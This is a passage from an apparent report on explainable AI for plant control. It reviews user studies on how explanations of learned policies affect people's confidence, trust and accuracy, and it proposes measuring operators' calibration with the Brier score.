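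People rated their understanding almost equally for the video and the sentence, although they were right nearly twice as often with the video. They rated the expected rewards lowest, although that display came second in accuracy. A designer who chose by ratings would therefore have kept the sentence and dropped the expected rewards. Confidence predicted accuracy only for the video, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. With the sentence, the 48 "very confident" answers were right only 21% of the time.

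Towers and colleagues conclude that users were generally overconfident and that researchers shouldn't judge explanations by self-ratings. The results support the second conclusion especially well. "Confident" doesn't correspond to an exact percentage, but it is hard to reconcile with answers that were right 24% of the time. Some participants said the task or the explanations confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions.

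More importantly for this section's question, everyone in the experiment saw explanations, so the results can't show that explanations raised anyone's confidence. People may be overconfident about a game-playing program's goals even without explanations.

### Comparisons with no explanation

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, divided 286 online participants among seven kinds of explanation and a condition with no explanation. Participants answered 14 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, such as which season suits a hiker with pollen allergies. A virtual assistant suggested an answer to each question, and five of its suggestions were wrong. The researchers wrote the explanations to support the assistant's suggestions, including the wrong ones.

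The kind of explanation had no significant effect on trust, how often people accepted the advice, accuracy or speed. It changed only how explainable people rated the assistant on a 30-item questionnaire. Descriptions of what would have led to a different answer scored highest, at 177, compared with 158 for no explanation and 145 for a table of probabilities. A sentence such as "85% of experts agreed on this answer" scored 166, although it gave less information than the table.

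People who felt they understood the assistant, as measured by the explainability score, tended to trust it (correlation 0.56) but were hardly better at answering (correlation 0.15). Silva and colleagues take the small correlation with accuracy as a sign that explainability improves performance. The comparison between groups is a better test of that claim, and it showed no improvement, but with about 36 people in each group it could easily have missed a modest one.

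This experiment therefore doesn't support the fear that explanations automatically inflate trust, but other work does. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent and relied on it more. Tatasciore and colleagues found that a fuller display made people more willing to agree with a program, whether it was right or wrong. The effect seems to depend on the task and the display, so a plant would have to measure it for its own screens.

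### Preferred formats and useful formats

*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) compared which explanations 231 online participants preferred with how well they could use them. A decision tree drove a simulated car on a motorway, and its rules were shown as a tree diagram, a paragraph, simplified and indented text, or a short program. All four were completely faithful to the tree, so any difference in results came from the format. Participants watched the car for a minute, predicted its next actions in four short clips, and then predicted them again with one of the explanations.

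People made significantly more correct predictions with the tree than with either text. But they rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program. Trust did not differ significantly between formats.

The tree's advantage over the simplified text was smaller for participants with little computer-science experience. Many operators have no programming background, so a tree may not be the best format for them.

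The researchers also varied the opening video. Half the participants saw the car crash and half saw it finish, although the same policy drove it both times. Seeing the crash worsened people's attitude to the explained system but did not affect their prediction scores. Similarly, an upset during an operator's first week with a controller could lower their opinion of the display, even though it is as informative as before.

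### Explanations during a fast task

In the experiments so far, people could stop and read. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested explanations given while people were working. Its 38 participants played Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and a learned agent cook together in a cramped kitchen. The agent chose a subtask before each action, and the computer reported it in a sentence such as "I want to put onion in pot". Fourteen people saw the sentences, ten heard them, and fourteen got none.

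Continuous reports overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so the final version spaced reports at least six seconds apart and gave them only at moments that mattered for coordination, such as when the person blocked the agent's way. Several people in the text group still didn't notice the sentences until later sessions.

Explanations brought no significant benefit. People without them averaged 125 points and people with them averaged 114 (p = 0.14), and workload did not differ significantly. Scores rose fastest between sessions for people who heard the sentences, but this difference could also be chance (p = 0.24). The researchers had planned for a large effect and acknowledge that the experiment was too small to detect a medium one, so the result doesn't show that such explanations are useless.

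People who heard the sentences also tended to trust the agent less (p = 0.10). The researchers suggest that the agent sometimes changed its subtask halfway through, so its actions no longer matched what it had announced. A plant display that shows the policy's next move could have the same problem if the policy revises that move every 20 seconds.

### Explanations that improved judgement

Some explanations have helped people judge when to rely on a learned policy. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied what happens after an update. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected moves they disagreed with. The computer then offered a different policy that fitted the corrections better. The new policy could still be worse overall, and the researchers told participants so. This happened five times, and the analysis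 covered 280 people in four groups:

- One group only read that the agent had changed, and had to accept the update.
- One saw the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected.
- One saw them on a random board.
- One saw them on the board where their scores differed most.

When an update made the agent worse across all boards, people who saw the most different board made the right choice 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the corrected board did so only 42.0% of the time, which is below chance. They tended to accept a policy that had fixed the fault they were shown.

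At the end, participants chose whether to play for a bonus themselves or let the agent play. In the group that saw the most different board, people who chose the agent had better agents than people who didn't (p = 0.006), but there was no such difference in the other groups. This is calibrated reliance, and a questionnaire would not have revealed it, because satisfaction with the demonstrations did not differ significantly between groups. People even rated the corrected board higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent.

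Huber and colleagues tested 133 people with three Pacman agents. Clips of moments when the choice of move mattered most helped people pick the better agent more than clips of typical play did. Adding saliency maps to the clips of important moments did not help significantly. People also preferred the clips that helped them more, so preference and usefulness don't always conflict.

Both experiments showed people behaviour rather than a description of the network, in situations where a bad policy would look bad. The displays that failed in the Pacman goal experiment described a single moment and left people to infer the rest. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a related result for question answering. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12%.

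A plant could use this method when engineers retrain a controller. The old and new policies would look almost identical in steady running, so the engineers could show operators both policies on a simulator with pump 2 at its maximum, where one might reverse pump 1 and the other might leave level 1 below its target. They would need a trustworthy plant model and a score for choosing situations. They should show more than one, because a policy that does better in the most extreme case can still be worse on average.

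### From games to control rooms

Operators would probably do better than these participants. They know the plant, so a bar labelled "level 2" means more to them than a bright patch on a game screen. The participants in the Pacman study met four unfamiliar displays in about 14 minutes, whereas an operator would use one display for months. Slow processes also give operators time to check forecasts. In the four-tank plant, they can compare a forecast with the real level within five minutes, and repeated feedback should improve their calibration.

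But operators get most of their feedback from normal running. If a controller fails twice a year and five crews share the shifts, each crew will see a failure about once every two and a half years. Operators would learn that the controller is usually right without learning to recognize when it is wrong. The participants in these experiments encountered wrong advice or harmful updates within minutes, so they had more reason to be careful.

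Expertise doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence either. In a full-scope nuclear simulator, Lau, Skraaning and Jamieson found that operators judged their own performance less realistically when they had to rely on their knowledge rather than procedures, and when they felt their workload was extreme. Both conditions are likely in a forced takeover. *Situation awareness and habitual or resting bias* (Catherwood, 2022) suggests that a gap between actual and perceived awareness may help explain why well-trained fire crews make mistakes under pressure.

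Operators will probably understand a display better than online participants do, but their confidence may be no better calibrated in an unfamiliar upset. This remains a guess, because there is little research on cognitive biases in process control (Laarni, 2019). Researchers could test it by giving students and operators the same simplified plant, as Ulrich did with a nuclear simulation called Rancor.

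### Measuring confidence and accuracy together

An operator study should ask for a prediction and a confidence rating at the same time, before the outcome is visible. McGuinness's *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)* describes a suitable format, developed for military exercises, in which people judge statements about the situation as true or false and rate their confidence in each answer. For the four-tank plant, the statements could be "Pump 2 will speed up within a minute" and "Level 1 will be above its starting point in two minutes". About half should be false, so that an operator who agrees with everything gets no advantage.

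The scoring rule needs care. Tambwekar and Gombolay added the confidence rating for a right answer and subtracted it for a wrong one. This rewards exaggeration. A person who is right 60% of the time averages 0.12 points per question by honestly claiming 60% confidence, and 0.20 by claiming to be certain. The Brier score avoids this:

$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the stated probability that answer $i$ is right, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The same person now scores 0.24 by stating their confidence honestly and 0.40 by claiming certainty.

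Suppose operators use three screens and, for simplicity, give the same confidence for every answer.

| Screen | Correct | Confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary displays | 60% | 65% | 0.24 |
| Display A added | 80% | 82% | 0.16 |
| Display B added | 62% | 85% | 0.29 |

Both displays raise operators' confidence by about 20 percentage points, so a questionnaire would show little difference between them. With Display A, operators' understanding improves enough to justify the increase, but Display B leaves them worse calibrated than if they had answered "50%" to every question, which would score 0.25.

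Researchers should also check whether operators are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Someone who reports 60% confidence every time and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated on average but can't tell which expectations to check. A bonus can encourage honest ratings. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), an experiment on AI assessments of skin lesions, participants earned a bonus for accurately estimating the quality of the AI's predictions, which rewarded neither high nor low trust.

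Researchers could add these questions to the takeover experiment outlined earlier. A good display would make operators more confident in the controller when it is right and less confident when it is failing. If the false explanation in that experiment raised confidence as much as the true one, operators would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than to its content.
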